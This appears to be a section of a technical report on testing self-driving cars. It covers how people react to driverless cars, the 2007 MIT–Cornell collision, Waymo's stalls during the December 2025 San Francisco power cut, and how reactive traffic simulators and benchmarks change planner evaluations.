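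If drivers were taking dangerous advantage of driverless cars, crash records might show it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven cars. Waymos were also involved in 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The exact figures depend on the researchers' judgements, based on written descriptions, about which Waymo crashes a reasonable person would have reported. The study can't show that drivers behave normally around Waymos, since a car that brakes early and gently could make up for people who follow it too closely, but it is evidence against a large increase in risk.

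### What people say, and what pedestrians do

Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people, nearly all of whom regularly met driverless cars in US cities. Fifty mentioned the sensors as a way to recognise the cars. Nineteen said that they or others were more cautious around them, 17 mentioned letting the car go first, and 10 taking advantage of it. One described waiting until the last second and then stepping off the kerb to make a car stop. Another cycled slower and slower in front of a Cruise car to see whether it would stop completely, and it did. Twenty-three said the cars drove much like people, which led them to treat the cars as ordinary traffic.

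These counts don't measure how common each behaviour is among the public, because the interviewers recorded what people brought up, one person could mention several kinds of behaviour, and seven of the 52 interviewees came from an online forum for self-driving car enthusiasts. The interviews do show that the changes go in both directions. If some people become more careful while others start bluffing, the average could stay the same, but the car would still need testing against both kinds of behaviour.

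Questionnaire results are also mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a survey of 493 Australians who were more inclined to cross in risky conditions in front of driverless cars than in front of human drivers, and two studies from Delft that found no significant difference. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025), pedestrians described themselves as more conservative around automated cars in most of the situations surveyed. Respondents have often never met a driverless car, so their answers may reflect the cars' reputation more than their own behaviour on the street.

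There is little field evidence on pedestrians. Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, searched a well-known set of recordings from Boston and Singapore and found 137 adults who made a complete crossing in front of the recording car. Their model predicted, second by second, whether each person would speed up or slow down. It was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing "slow down". Alozi and Hussein (2024), in *How do active road users act around autonomous vehicles?*, used far more material, 1,492 hours of trips, and found that cyclists were less cautious around the cars than pedestrians were. Neither study compared these encounters with similar ones involving human drivers, so they do not show whether people changed their behaviour because of the autonomous cars.

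There is reasonable evidence that drivers leave driverless cars somewhat less room, partly because of how the cars drive. Some pedestrians and cyclists test or exploit the cars, but no good field study has measured how many. The large-scale change in behaviour that Millard-Ball's model predicts has not appeared in these data, perhaps because real driverless cars do not always stop and most people would rather not test whether one will.

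### What this does to recorded data

Developers rely heavily on recordings of real traffic to train and test driving software. A recording made around a human-driven car shows how people behaved towards a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues warn that a driverless car tuned to such data may treat a gap of 7.58 metres as normal and not slow down as a precaution, and they recommend at least two metres of extra space. But if the extra space is part of why people cut in, adding more could lead to more cut-ins, and developers would have to measure the gaps again.

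Recordings made around driverless cars also go out of date. The dataset in the 2026 study was introduced in 2021, and Waymo has since changed how assertively its cars drive. People who cut in front of the cars in those recordings were responding to older software. Log replay preserves those responses because other road users repeat their recorded movements exactly, and a simulator trained to imitate recorded reactions will reproduce them too.

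Putting the new software on a few cars and comparing them with cars running the old version, on the same streets and in the same weeks, would show how people react to a different manoeuvre, but not how their behaviour will change as they get used to it. If 5 per cent of a fleet has the new software and the cars all look alike, nearly everyone who meets one has formed their expectations from the other 95 per cent. They will start to learn how the new version behaves only when most of the cars have it, after the trial has ended.

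## Robots meeting robots: a 2007 race collision and the 2025 San Francisco power cut

As robots become more common, they meet each other as well as people. These encounters are also hard to test, even though a program doesn't get curious about a robot or learn to bluff it, as a person might. Robots running programs from different teams can collide even if each program did well in its own tests, and hundreds of robots running the same program can get stuck on the same evening.

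### Skynet and Talos

On 3 November 2007 eleven driverless cars raced through the streets of a disused air force base in Victorville, California. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the race, called the Urban Challenge. It was the first event at which so many full-size driverless cars had to deal with each other as well as with human drivers. Each car had to cover 60 miles while obeying California's traffic code. A DARPA driver followed each car and could pause it by radio.

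About four and a half hours into the race, Cornell's car, Skynet, and MIT's car, Talos, collided at walking pace. Both were scraped but finished the race. The two teams compared their cars' logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the collision from them.

Skynet reached the junction first and had to turn sharply onto a one-way road, close to a row of concrete barriers. Cornell's software drew each lane by joining GPS points that DARPA had supplied. This works on a straight road, but on this turn it cut off part of the real lane, and the barriers filled much of what was left. With so little room, small sensor errors made the software calculate that it had no way through, so Skynet kept stopping and starting. Then the software matched some sensor readings to the wrong objects and registered an obstacle that did not exist.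 It deleted the obstacle after about two seconds, but had already marked the lane as blocked. Its routine for blocked lanes made Skynet back up, try again under looser rules, and finally wait.

Talos should have queued behind Skynet and the DARPA car following it. A bug in MIT's software made Talos treat the lane as three metres wider on the left than it was, so it squeezed past the DARPA car to the stop line. It checked for traffic from the left, found none, and set off round Skynet.

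MIT's software sorted everything into static and moving objects, without trying to recognise vehicles, and marked off a no-go area in front of anything moving. It classed an object as moving only at 3 metres per second or more, because a wall can appear to move when the car's viewpoint changes. Skynet never went that fast at the junction, so it was classed as static.

| What happened | Skynet's software | Talos's software |
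|---|---|---|
| Skynet reverses | The lane ahead is blocked, so back up | Something now occupies the stop line, so wait |
| Skynet stands in the junction | There is still no way through, so wait | A static object has a gap beside it, so drive round |
| Skynet moves off at 1.5 m/s as Talos passes | The path is clear, and Talos is outside the lane | The object is still static, but the gap is shrinking |
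| The last half second | Talos will hold its speed and direction | No safe path is left, so brake and keep the last steering |

Talos's last workable path curved right, across Skynet's front, because the car had to line up with its new lane. So it braked while turning into Skynet. Talos had open road to its left, but its software treated the lane's edge as a limit even in an emergency. Skynet's side-facing sensors measured position poorly and did not measure speed, and its software began tracking Talos as a moving object only a second before the impact.

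Apart from the lane-widening bug, most of this came from reasonable decisions. MIT had tried recognising vehicles earlier in 2007, but during a trial mission the software briefly lost track of a car, mistook it for a new arrival when it reappeared, and made Talos go out of turn. To avoid such errors, the team switched to classifying objects only as static or moving, which left the software with no category for a car that has stopped but is about to move. The teams had also tuned their cars for a qualifying test that required merging quickly to escape oncoming traffic, so both cars hurried towards the same lane even though they were on a one-way road.

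### What each team could have tested

To rehearse this encounter, MIT would have needed a car that backs up in an empty junction, stops, and creeps forward just as another car overtakes it. Human test drivers rarely do that, and the program that did it belonged to Cornell. Cornell would have needed a car that squeezes past a queue and cuts in at close range. Fletcher and colleagues attributed the collision to "confounding assumptions across the two vehicle architectures". Testing all 55 pairs of the eleven teams' programs would have required competitors to lend each other their cars or code.

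MIT could have found some of the causes in its own testing, though. The paper describes the lane-widening bug as a matter of test coverage. Talos's failure to recognise slow vehicles as moving had also shown up about an hour and a half earlier, when another team's car, Caroline, rolled slowly towards it. Talos's software treated Caroline as a static object and kept adjusting its path round it until the two cars touched. A person driving slowly towards Talos on a test track could have exposed the same weakness. MIT could not have learned alone how often other robots would move slowly in junctions.

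The human drivers at the race kept their distance from the robots. When Skynet stopped in the wrong lane earlier in the day, one DARPA driver mounted the kerb to get past it, although there was room on the road. Others were unnerved at having nobody to make eye contact with, and watched the robots' front wheels for a hint of what they would do. A rule against driving close in front of any occupied vehicle, even a stationary one, would have prevented the collision without Talos having to predict what Skynet would do. But Talos's software would have had to tell an occupied car from a parked one, and Skynet looked much like the parked cars in the qualifying tests.

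For the longer term, the paper suggests that cars tell each other their intentions by radio. This helps only if the other car has a radio and sends accurate information. It might have helped less than expected here, because Skynet's software had no plan to move until the path happened to clear, just as Talos pulled out. Still, a message that Skynet was setting off would have reached Talos's software even though the movement was too slow for it to detect.

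### Two cars with the same software

Cars from the same company can still touch each other, even though they should not face the problem of unfamiliar software. On 6 December 2025, two empty Waymo robotaxis touched at low speed while making a multi-point turn in a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third could not get past them. A resident trying to leave his garage called it a "Waymo standoff", according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. Waymo said it was looking into the contact and has not published a cause.

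Cars running identical programs can get in each other's way because they react identically. Suppose two cars are nose to nose, and each waits two seconds and then moves if the other is still. Both set off together, detect movement and stop, then do the same thing two seconds later. Two human drivers would almost immediately start moving at different times. A random delay would fix this fault, but the cars may also have different information. One may clearly see the gap between the bumpers while a parked van hides it from the other.

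Waymo can test for this in a way that MIT and Cornell could not, by running two copies of its own software in one simulated street. Both copies have to be live, because a car that only repeats a recorded turn will never wait for the other.

### The evening of 20 December 2025

Two weeks after the standoff, a substation fire cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes a car asked remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company had set up these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

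According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and increased its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, and one car could make several. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually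 drove on by itself. KQED reports that Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and a public transport vehicle by 41. Dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city says that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, which by itself raised emergency calls.

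Philip Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, considered three explanations. The wireless network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. Waymo's later description of a backlog fits the third explanation best, though it would also fit a staff shortage. Smith also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others.

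### A queue that feeds itself

Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how fast it answered them, so the figures here are invented. If staff receive 25 requests a minute and can answer 20, the backlog grows by five a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that sends a request at that point waits 15 minutes for an answer.

Those rates are probably too high for San Francisco, where 7,000 crossings in the six hours before the suspension would be only about 20 a minute. But the delay depends only on the ratio of the two rates. With 2.5 requests and two answers a minute, the backlog after an hour is 30 cars and the delay is still 15 minutes.

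The waiting cars also create work. Suppose that each one leads to an extra request every 50 minutes, because another Waymo gets stuck behind it or goes round by a street with more dark signals. With N cars waiting, the backlog then grows by 5 + 0.02N a minute, and after t minutes

N = 250 × (e^(0.02t) − 1)

After an hour this gives 580 waiting cars and a delay of 29 minutes, about twice as long as before.

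The feedback matters even more once the original trouble eases. Suppose that after an hour the power starts to come back and new requests fall to 15 a minute, five fewer than the staff can handle. Without feedback, the backlog of 300 clears in another hour. With feedback, the 580 waiting cars add 11.6 requests a minute, so the total is 26.6 and the backlog keeps growing. At 15 new requests a minute, the tipping point is 250 waiting cars, which the queue passes after about 35 minutes. An operator who cuts new requests to that rate after half an hour recovers, but after an hour would also have to take cars off the road or bring in staff. It is unknown whether Waymo's queue passed such a point, but the arithmetic supports Koopman's complaint that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems.

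The order in which staff answer requests also matters. If ten Waymos stand in a row and the one at the front sent its request last, staff who work through requests in order of arrival will first answer nine cars that cannot move. Smith says that freeing one car may require freeing another first, which is hard for a system that treats every car as independent. Waymo has since told the city that it has created a form of triage, according to SFCTA.

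On an ordinary day the staffing looks adequate. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. The agents answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously, and most requests presumably come from different places for different reasons. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studied how many people a remote assistance centre needs when requests arrive in batches. With the invented staff above, 600 requests spread evenly over an hour use half of the capacity. If all 600 arrive together, the last car waits half an hour.

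### Why one car's record looks fine

Suppose a tester puts one Waymo in front of a dark traffic signal a thousand times. It crosses unaided 900 times and requests confirmation 100 times, and staff reply within seconds each time. All thousand tests would pass, and that result would be correct, because the car does wait for help when it should.

The problem in December was the delay in replies, which depends on how many other cars are sending requests, not on the car or the junction. In the one-car test the quick reply is a fixed input, just as the other road users are in log replay, so testing more junctions in more kinds of weather would not reveal the problem. The smaller power cuts did not reveal it either, because there is hardly any queue when requests stay below the staff's capacity. If 600 cars send 20 requests a minute, the staff in the invented example just keep up on average. With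 750 cars running the same software, they fall steadily behind. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time of the power cut and nearly 4,500 by November 2026.

Copies can also fail together without any queue. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), and the cause was still under investigation the next day. Gioino (2026) reports that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours.

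Suppose that each car in a fleet of 100 breaks down on one day in a thousand. If the breakdowns are independent, one car stops about every ten days and a tow truck deals with it. If they all come from one shared fault, nothing happens for nearly three years and then 100 cars stop at once. The average number of breakdowns is the same, and a test of a single car, however long, gives the same record in both cases. Only the second closes the elevated roads. (Waymo's freeway entries in the spring of 2026, twelve of them on two days, had some of this pattern.)

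### What a fleet test would need

An operator can make a first check without a simulator by estimating how often each car would request help in a citywide power cut, multiplying by the number of cars, and comparing the result with the number of requests its staff can answer. It should repeat the calculation whenever the fleet grows. Outsiders can't do this calculation because all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars.

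A fuller test would run hundreds of copies of the software in one simulated city, so that a stopped car blocks the cars behind it. The simulation would have to include everything the copies share, such as assistance staff, the hotline, retrieval crews, the wireless network and depots. The event that disables the signals may also disable some of these. On 20 December, Waymo started recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. The test would make all the cars face the same problem at once, and measure the longest wait, the number of blocked lanes and the time taken to clear them. Collisions per mile would be almost useless as a measure, since most of the cars in the power cut were standing still.

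Tests should also cover the operator's decisions, because someone has to notice the surge, suspend the service and find somewhere for the cars to go. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, so stopping new rides did not quickly clear the streets. SFMTA asks for emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, exercises in which company and city staff talk through an emergency, and rehearsals on real roads where a city wants them. Its records suggest that a rehearsal could have been useful, since on 8 June 2025, six months before the power cut, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. A state law now requires operators to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

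Waymo told the regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules, because the company had already found improvements. An alert now warns its staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of these requests. Both changes are sensible, and the second can help a lot, since cutting 25 requests a minute to 19 stops the invented queue from building up. But marking a blackout helps only with dark signals. Waymos were stranded again in the Fourth of July gridlock of 2026, some with flat batteries (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). On 18 November the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis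 get stuck*).

Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, and that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants them to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. An earthquake would be a harder test than the power cut because it could put the phone network and the roads to the depots out of use, as well as the traffic signals. Simulating an earthquake would also require modelling human drivers who swerve round the stopped robotaxis, get stuck behind them or abandon their own cars, and recordings of ordinary traffic contain very little of that behaviour.

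## Simulated traffic that has to react

Simulators for driving software usually start from recorded traffic. A vehicle with sensors drives through a city and logs the positions of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it. The simulator rebuilds that scene and puts the new software in control of the recording vehicle. The new software will not drive exactly as the original driver did, so the simulator's developers have to choose how everyone else moves.

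### What goes wrong when the recording plays on

The simplest way to simulate traffic is log replay, which repeats the recorded movements of other road users. This works well while the tested car stays close to its recorded path. But *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the widely used simulator nuPlan, says that the simulation "quickly diverges" once the software acts differently from the recording.

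In a hypothetical example, two cars travel at 10 metres per second, 15 metres apart. The new software controls the front car and brakes at 4 metres per second squared because someone is standing at the kerb. The car behind is replayed from a recording, so it keeps its recorded speed and hits the front car 2.75 seconds later. The simulator logs a collision, although nearly any real driver would have braked.

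Replay can also make the software look better than it is. Suppose a driver on the main road slowed down to let the recording vehicle in from a ramp. In the replay, that gap opens on time even if the tested car does nothing to prompt it. Yadav and Meisen (2026) point out in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that software trained on replay can learn to wait for a guaranteed gap instead of negotiating for one.

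Some simulators make the other cars follow a rule instead. The most common rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), sets each car's acceleration from its speed, its preferred speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The car therefore brakes when the tested car slows in front of it. But Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, explain that IDM does not account for vehicles in the next lane, so a car following it ignores another car that is trying to enter its lane, then brakes too hard once that car is in front. In nuPlan, pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements even when the cars follow the rule, because the developers found that pedestrians and cyclists were often uncooperative and hard to model.

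Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replaying recorded traffic makes road users seem much more aggressive than they really are, because replayed cars never give way, and that rule-based cars are too accommodating. They wanted simulated traffic between the two.

### Predicting every road user's next move

A learned traffic model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict, from the scene so far, what each road user will do next. One such model, SMART, works much like a language model. It divides driving into half-second movements, using a vocabulary of 1,024 typical ones, and predicts each road user's next movement from the map and everyone's earlier movements. Hagedorn and colleagues trained a small version on 150,000 recorded scenes in four days on one graphics processor.

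At each step, the simulator applies two functions:

car(t+1) = π(map, car(0…t), traffic(0…t))

traffic(t+1) = q(map, car(0…t), traffic(0…t))

Here π is the tested software and q is the traffic model. Both receive the map and everyone's positions up to time t. π returns the tested car's next position, and q returns everyone else's. The simulator adds these positions to the history and repeats the step, typically ten times per simulated second. If the tested car brakes early, q receives its new position and can make the car behind brake too. Log replay is the special case in which q ignores the history and reads the next positions from the recording.

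A learned q gives probabilities for many possible next moves, so a whole simulated scene also has a probability, which is a product over all the steps:

P(scene) = ∏ₜ π(car(t+1) | history) × q(traffic(t+1) | history)

The multiplication is valid only if the two next moves are independent given the history. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, which sets the rules of a contest for traffic models, requires this independence so that a traffic model could in principle work with new releases of the driving software.

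The simulator also has to pick one move from these probabilities. Hagedorn and colleagues always take the most probable one, which makes the runs repeatable. But if a model gives a 70 per cent chance that a driver yields, that driver will yield in every run, and the car will never be tested against a driver who doesn't. The model also cannot reproduce how real pedestrians and drivers may get used to the tested car over weeks.

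### A contest in which one model moves everybody

Entrants in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, get one second of recorded history from a scene with up to 128 road users. They have to simulate the next eight seconds 32 times.

The recording shows only one of the many things that could have happened next, so Waymo checks how probable it is among the simulated futures instead of simply measuring how far each one strays from it. For each feature, such as speed, distance to the nearest object or collisions, Waymo makes a histogram of the 32 simulated futures and finds the probability of the recorded value. If a car has stopped in 24 of the futures and is still moving in 8, and the real car was still moving, the model gets about 0.25 for that moment. In 2023 the best entry had a combined score of 0.645. A copy of the recording would have scored 0.722, and cars that kept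 their speed and direction scored 0.287.

Entrants also have to simulate the vehicle that made the recording. The rules require a separate component for it, but the entrant supplies both components and Waymo scores both on how well they imitate the recording. The contest therefore doesn't test how the simulated traffic reacts to a car that does something the entrant's model would not have predicted. Montali and colleagues recognised this in 2023 and suggested testing entries with driving software that the entrant does not control. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there was no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

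### Cars that leave the recorded path

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes control of the tested car away from the traffic model, moves the car along a path that differs from the recording, and measures whether the simulated traffic responds adequately.

They selected scenes from nuPlan recordings in which other vehicles were near enough to matter. In each scene, they ran a published driving program, Diffusion Planner, 16 times without navigation instructions and with extra randomness, to get varied but plausible paths. Automatic filters removed paths that were too close to the recorded one, left the road, were physically impossible, hardly affected anyone, or drove into stationary or slow vehicles. People then checked the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene.

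This produced 2,636 scenarios, each with one second of history and eight seconds of simulation. In 937 of them the tested car changes its timing, for example by stopping or setting off early. In 900 it changes its position across the road, for example by changing lanes, and in 799 it goes in a different direction. Under log replay, the tested car was in at least one collision in 83 per cent of scenarios.

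Zhang and colleagues then tested six learned models. The table compares runs where the model also moved the tested car to runs where that car followed its new path. It includes only collisions that were the simulated vehicle's fault.

| Traffic model | Average distance from the recording | At-fault collisions per scenario, model also moves the tested car | At-fault collisions per scenario, tested car on its new path |
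|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | – | 0.98 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.01 | 0.14 |

All the learned models do much better than replay, so they react. But the best three still cause about one collision in every seven scenarios. In one example, the tested car merges from a ramp onto a main road earlier than it did in the recording. TrajTok slows the car behind in time, but CATK slows it too little. CTG keeps the car behind close to its recorded movement, and that car hits the tested car.

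The rise from 0.01 to 0.14 overstates how badly the models react, because part of it comes from a harder scenario. When the model moves the tested car, the car need not follow the path that was chosen to cause trouble, so the scenario is easier. Running the tested car on its recorded path, but outside the model's control, would separate this effect from the models' reactions.

### Why imitation teaches so little about reacting

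A traffic model can become good at imitating recordings without learning much about reactions. To take invented figures, suppose that drivers carry on as they were in 99 of every 100 recorded moves and brake in the other because someone has cut in. A model that always predicts "carry on" would be right 99 per cent of the time, but it would never brake for a car that cuts in, which could cause a collision.

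Recordings also contain few emergencies to learn from. Montali and colleagues note that Waymo's data, for example, has few close calls. In training, SMART predicts each move from the recorded history, with some noise deliberately added. In a simulation, the history soon includes the tested car's unexpected moves and the model's own earlier errors. Zhang and colleagues blame this mismatch between training and simulation for the extra collisions.

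When one model controls all the traffic, including the tested car, the mismatch is smaller because the car does roughly what the model would predict.

This also affects how often the model should update its predictions. When it controls all the vehicles, frequent updates mainly let small errors build up, and earlier research found that slower updates gave more realistic results. When it doesn't control the car being tested, it needs regular updates on that car's position. Zhang and colleagues found that updating more than once a second generally reduced collisions, though not for every model.

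They conclude that more realistic traffic does not necessarily react better. One of their two examples is CATK, a version of SMART with extra training on its own simulated runs. It scores better than SMART on realism but has slightly more collisions when the tested car departs from the recording (0.1426 per scenario against 0.1419). That difference is about two collisions out of roughly 375, which is far too small to be meaningful.

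In the other, much stronger example, MTR strays farther from the recordings than CTG but causes less than a quarter as many collisions. Across the six models, though, the rank correlation between staying close to the recording and avoiding collisions is 0.6, which could be chance with so few models. The results show that a realism score cannot replace a test of reactions, but the two may still be related.

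### Testing the benchmark itself

Zhang and colleagues chose the scenarios to provoke conflict, so 0.14 is not how often a traffic model would spoil an ordinary test. If only one ordinary run in 50 contained such a conflict, about one run in 350 would end in a crash caused by a simulated driver. If good driving software causes a crash once in 10,000 runs, there would be about 28 of these false crashes for every real one, and somebody would have to tell them apart.

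In ReactSim-Bench, the tested car's path is fixed in advance, so the car never responds to what the others do. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who edges towards the next lane to get the car behind to make room. A sensible driver then watches that car and moves back if it doesn't yield, but the tested car in ReactSim-Bench carries on regardless. This is the reverse of log replay, in which the other cars follow fixed paths, and it tests only how the other cars react to the tested car.

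Simulated traffic can also avoid collisions without behaving as people would. Zhang and colleagues measure collisions, near-collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way, and physically implausible acceleration or steering, and they never count a stopped vehicle as at fault. Suppose a traffic model makes every vehicle brake at 5 metres per second squared from the start and then stand still. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would stop after two seconds and could not be at fault for anything in the remaining six. The braking is within the benchmark's limit of 6 metres per second squared, so this useless traffic would score well on nearly every measure. Montali and colleagues had already warned that a model can avoid collisions by not moving.

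The six models in the table learned from real driving, so they are unlikely to freeze like this, but a model trained to do well on the benchmark might. Some of the models also make vehicles move in ways that real cars rarely do. Vehicles controlled by SMART exceeded the acceleration limit in 9.7 per cent of steps, compared with 0.16 per cent in the recordings. Those controlled by MTR, which had few collisions, exceeded the steering limit in 14 per cent of steps, compared with 2.5 per cent in the recordings. Some of MTR's successful reactions may therefore be swerves that no car could make.

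The simulated reactions cannot be checked against the recordings, because the tested car did not take the new path when they were made. A real driver might have braked, swerved, sounded the horn or failed to notice. Testing the simulator therefore raises the oracle problem again. Zhang and colleagues report no results for a human driver, so it is unclear how many of the remaining collisions a person could have avoided.

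### The same driving software in different traffic

Poor traffic matters less if it gives the right verdict on the software being tested. Hagedorn and colleagues examined this with thirteen planners, the programs that choose a car's path. They also included a car that simply follows the path the human driver took. nuPlan scores each run from 0 to 100 for progress, safety margins and comfort, and gives zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. These are some of the average scores on about 1,100 scenarios:

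| Planner | Log replay | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic (SMART) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| CaRL | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| GameFormer | 81 | 82 | 78 |
| IDM as the planner | 76 | 77 | 77 |

The order hardly changes at the top, and across all thirteen planners the rank correlation between the replay scores and the scores in learned traffic is 0.96. The scores themselves change more. Diffusion Planner loses 12 points and PlanTF loses 13, which moves PlanTF from sixth place to eighth, while CaRL loses four. CaRL learned by driving in simulation, where its own actions affected what happened next, whereas Diffusion Planner and PlanTF learned by imitating recordings.

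The human path loses 18 points although the driving is exactly the same, because the human was reacting to what real people did and the simulated traffic behaves differently. *CaRL* (2025) reports that the human path's collision score fell from 98.8 under replay to 85.6 in rule-based traffic. The simulated traffic, as well as the planner, can therefore cause collisions.

Differences of two or three points are hard to interpret because the replay scores come from earlier papers. For example, *CaRL* reports a replay score of 91.3 for its own planner, while Hagedorn and colleagues list it at 94.

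*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with a different learned traffic model and got some opposite results. Both teams used Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenarios, and their scores with rule-based traffic agree to within about a point for the planners below.

| Planner | Rule-based traffic, Hagedorn and colleagues | SMART traffic | Rule-based traffic, Peng and colleagues | Peng and colleagues' learned traffic |
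|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 41 | 43 | 46 |

PDM-Closed, a planner that follows hand-written rules, beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic but loses to it by about eight points in Peng and colleagues' traffic. Both teams report that their learned traffic resembles recorded traffic more closely than rule-based traffic does, so measures of realism are not enough to decide which result to believe.

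Peng and colleagues see their result as evidence that the old rule-based traffic hid the strengths of planners that learn from data. They may be partly right, but the design of their simulator could also explain the result. Their model moves only the vehicles that interact most strongly with the tested car, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. This probably favours planners that imitate recorded drivers, and most of all the recorded human path, which gains 17 points.

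The scoring may also have affected both teams' results. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that some parts of nuPlan's score penalise a planner for departing from the recorded human drive, however well it drives. That drive becomes harder to follow the more the traffic reacts. The paper presents this as a partial explanation.

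Hagedorn and colleagues found much larger differences in ten scenarios with lane changes in dense traffic. CaRL scored 66 with rule-based traffic and 29 with SMART. PlanCNN, a planner that learned from recordings, fell from 61 to 0, and PDM-Closed fell from 62 to 46. With only ten scenarios, one run can change the average by up to ten points, but PlanCNN's average of 0 means that it failed in every scenario.

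Some researchers still prefer replay for testing because the results don't depend on the accuracy of a traffic model. For this reason, Yadav and Meisen train their planner partly in reactive traffic but test it only under replay. When the planner updated its path once a second, it collided in 2.24 per cent of runs after training on replay, 2.10 per cent after training in reactive traffic and 2.00 per cent after a mixture. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated training runs, so they are weak evidence for the mixture. Testing under replay might also miss part of the benefit of learning to negotiate, because replayed vehicles don't react to the planner.

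Developers can run the same planner in several kinds of traffic and rely on the conclusions that hold in all of them. GC-PGP scores between 41 and 46 in every column of the second table, so it is weak whichever traffic model is right. The choice between PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner depends on how real drivers would respond to each, and developers can't determine that from either simulator.

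## What planted faults and real bug records show

Simulating traffic that reacts and listing the situations a robot might meet both take a lot of work. People do this work on the assumption that more varied tests find more faults. Researchers have checked that assumption by planting faults in robot software to see which tests find them, and by studying records of bugs that developers have fixed. So far, the results suggest that variety matters less than one would expect from the crashes and recalls.

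### Seven faults in a simulated town

Hawkins and Alexander tried situation coverage in a simulator they wrote. It generates maps of a small town with straight roads, T-junctions and dead ends, and adds parked cars and moving cars that turn at random. The tested car has to reach a target without hitting anything, leaving the road or straying over the centre line. Its simulated laser scanner can't see through obstacles, so the software has to predict whether one parked car hides another.

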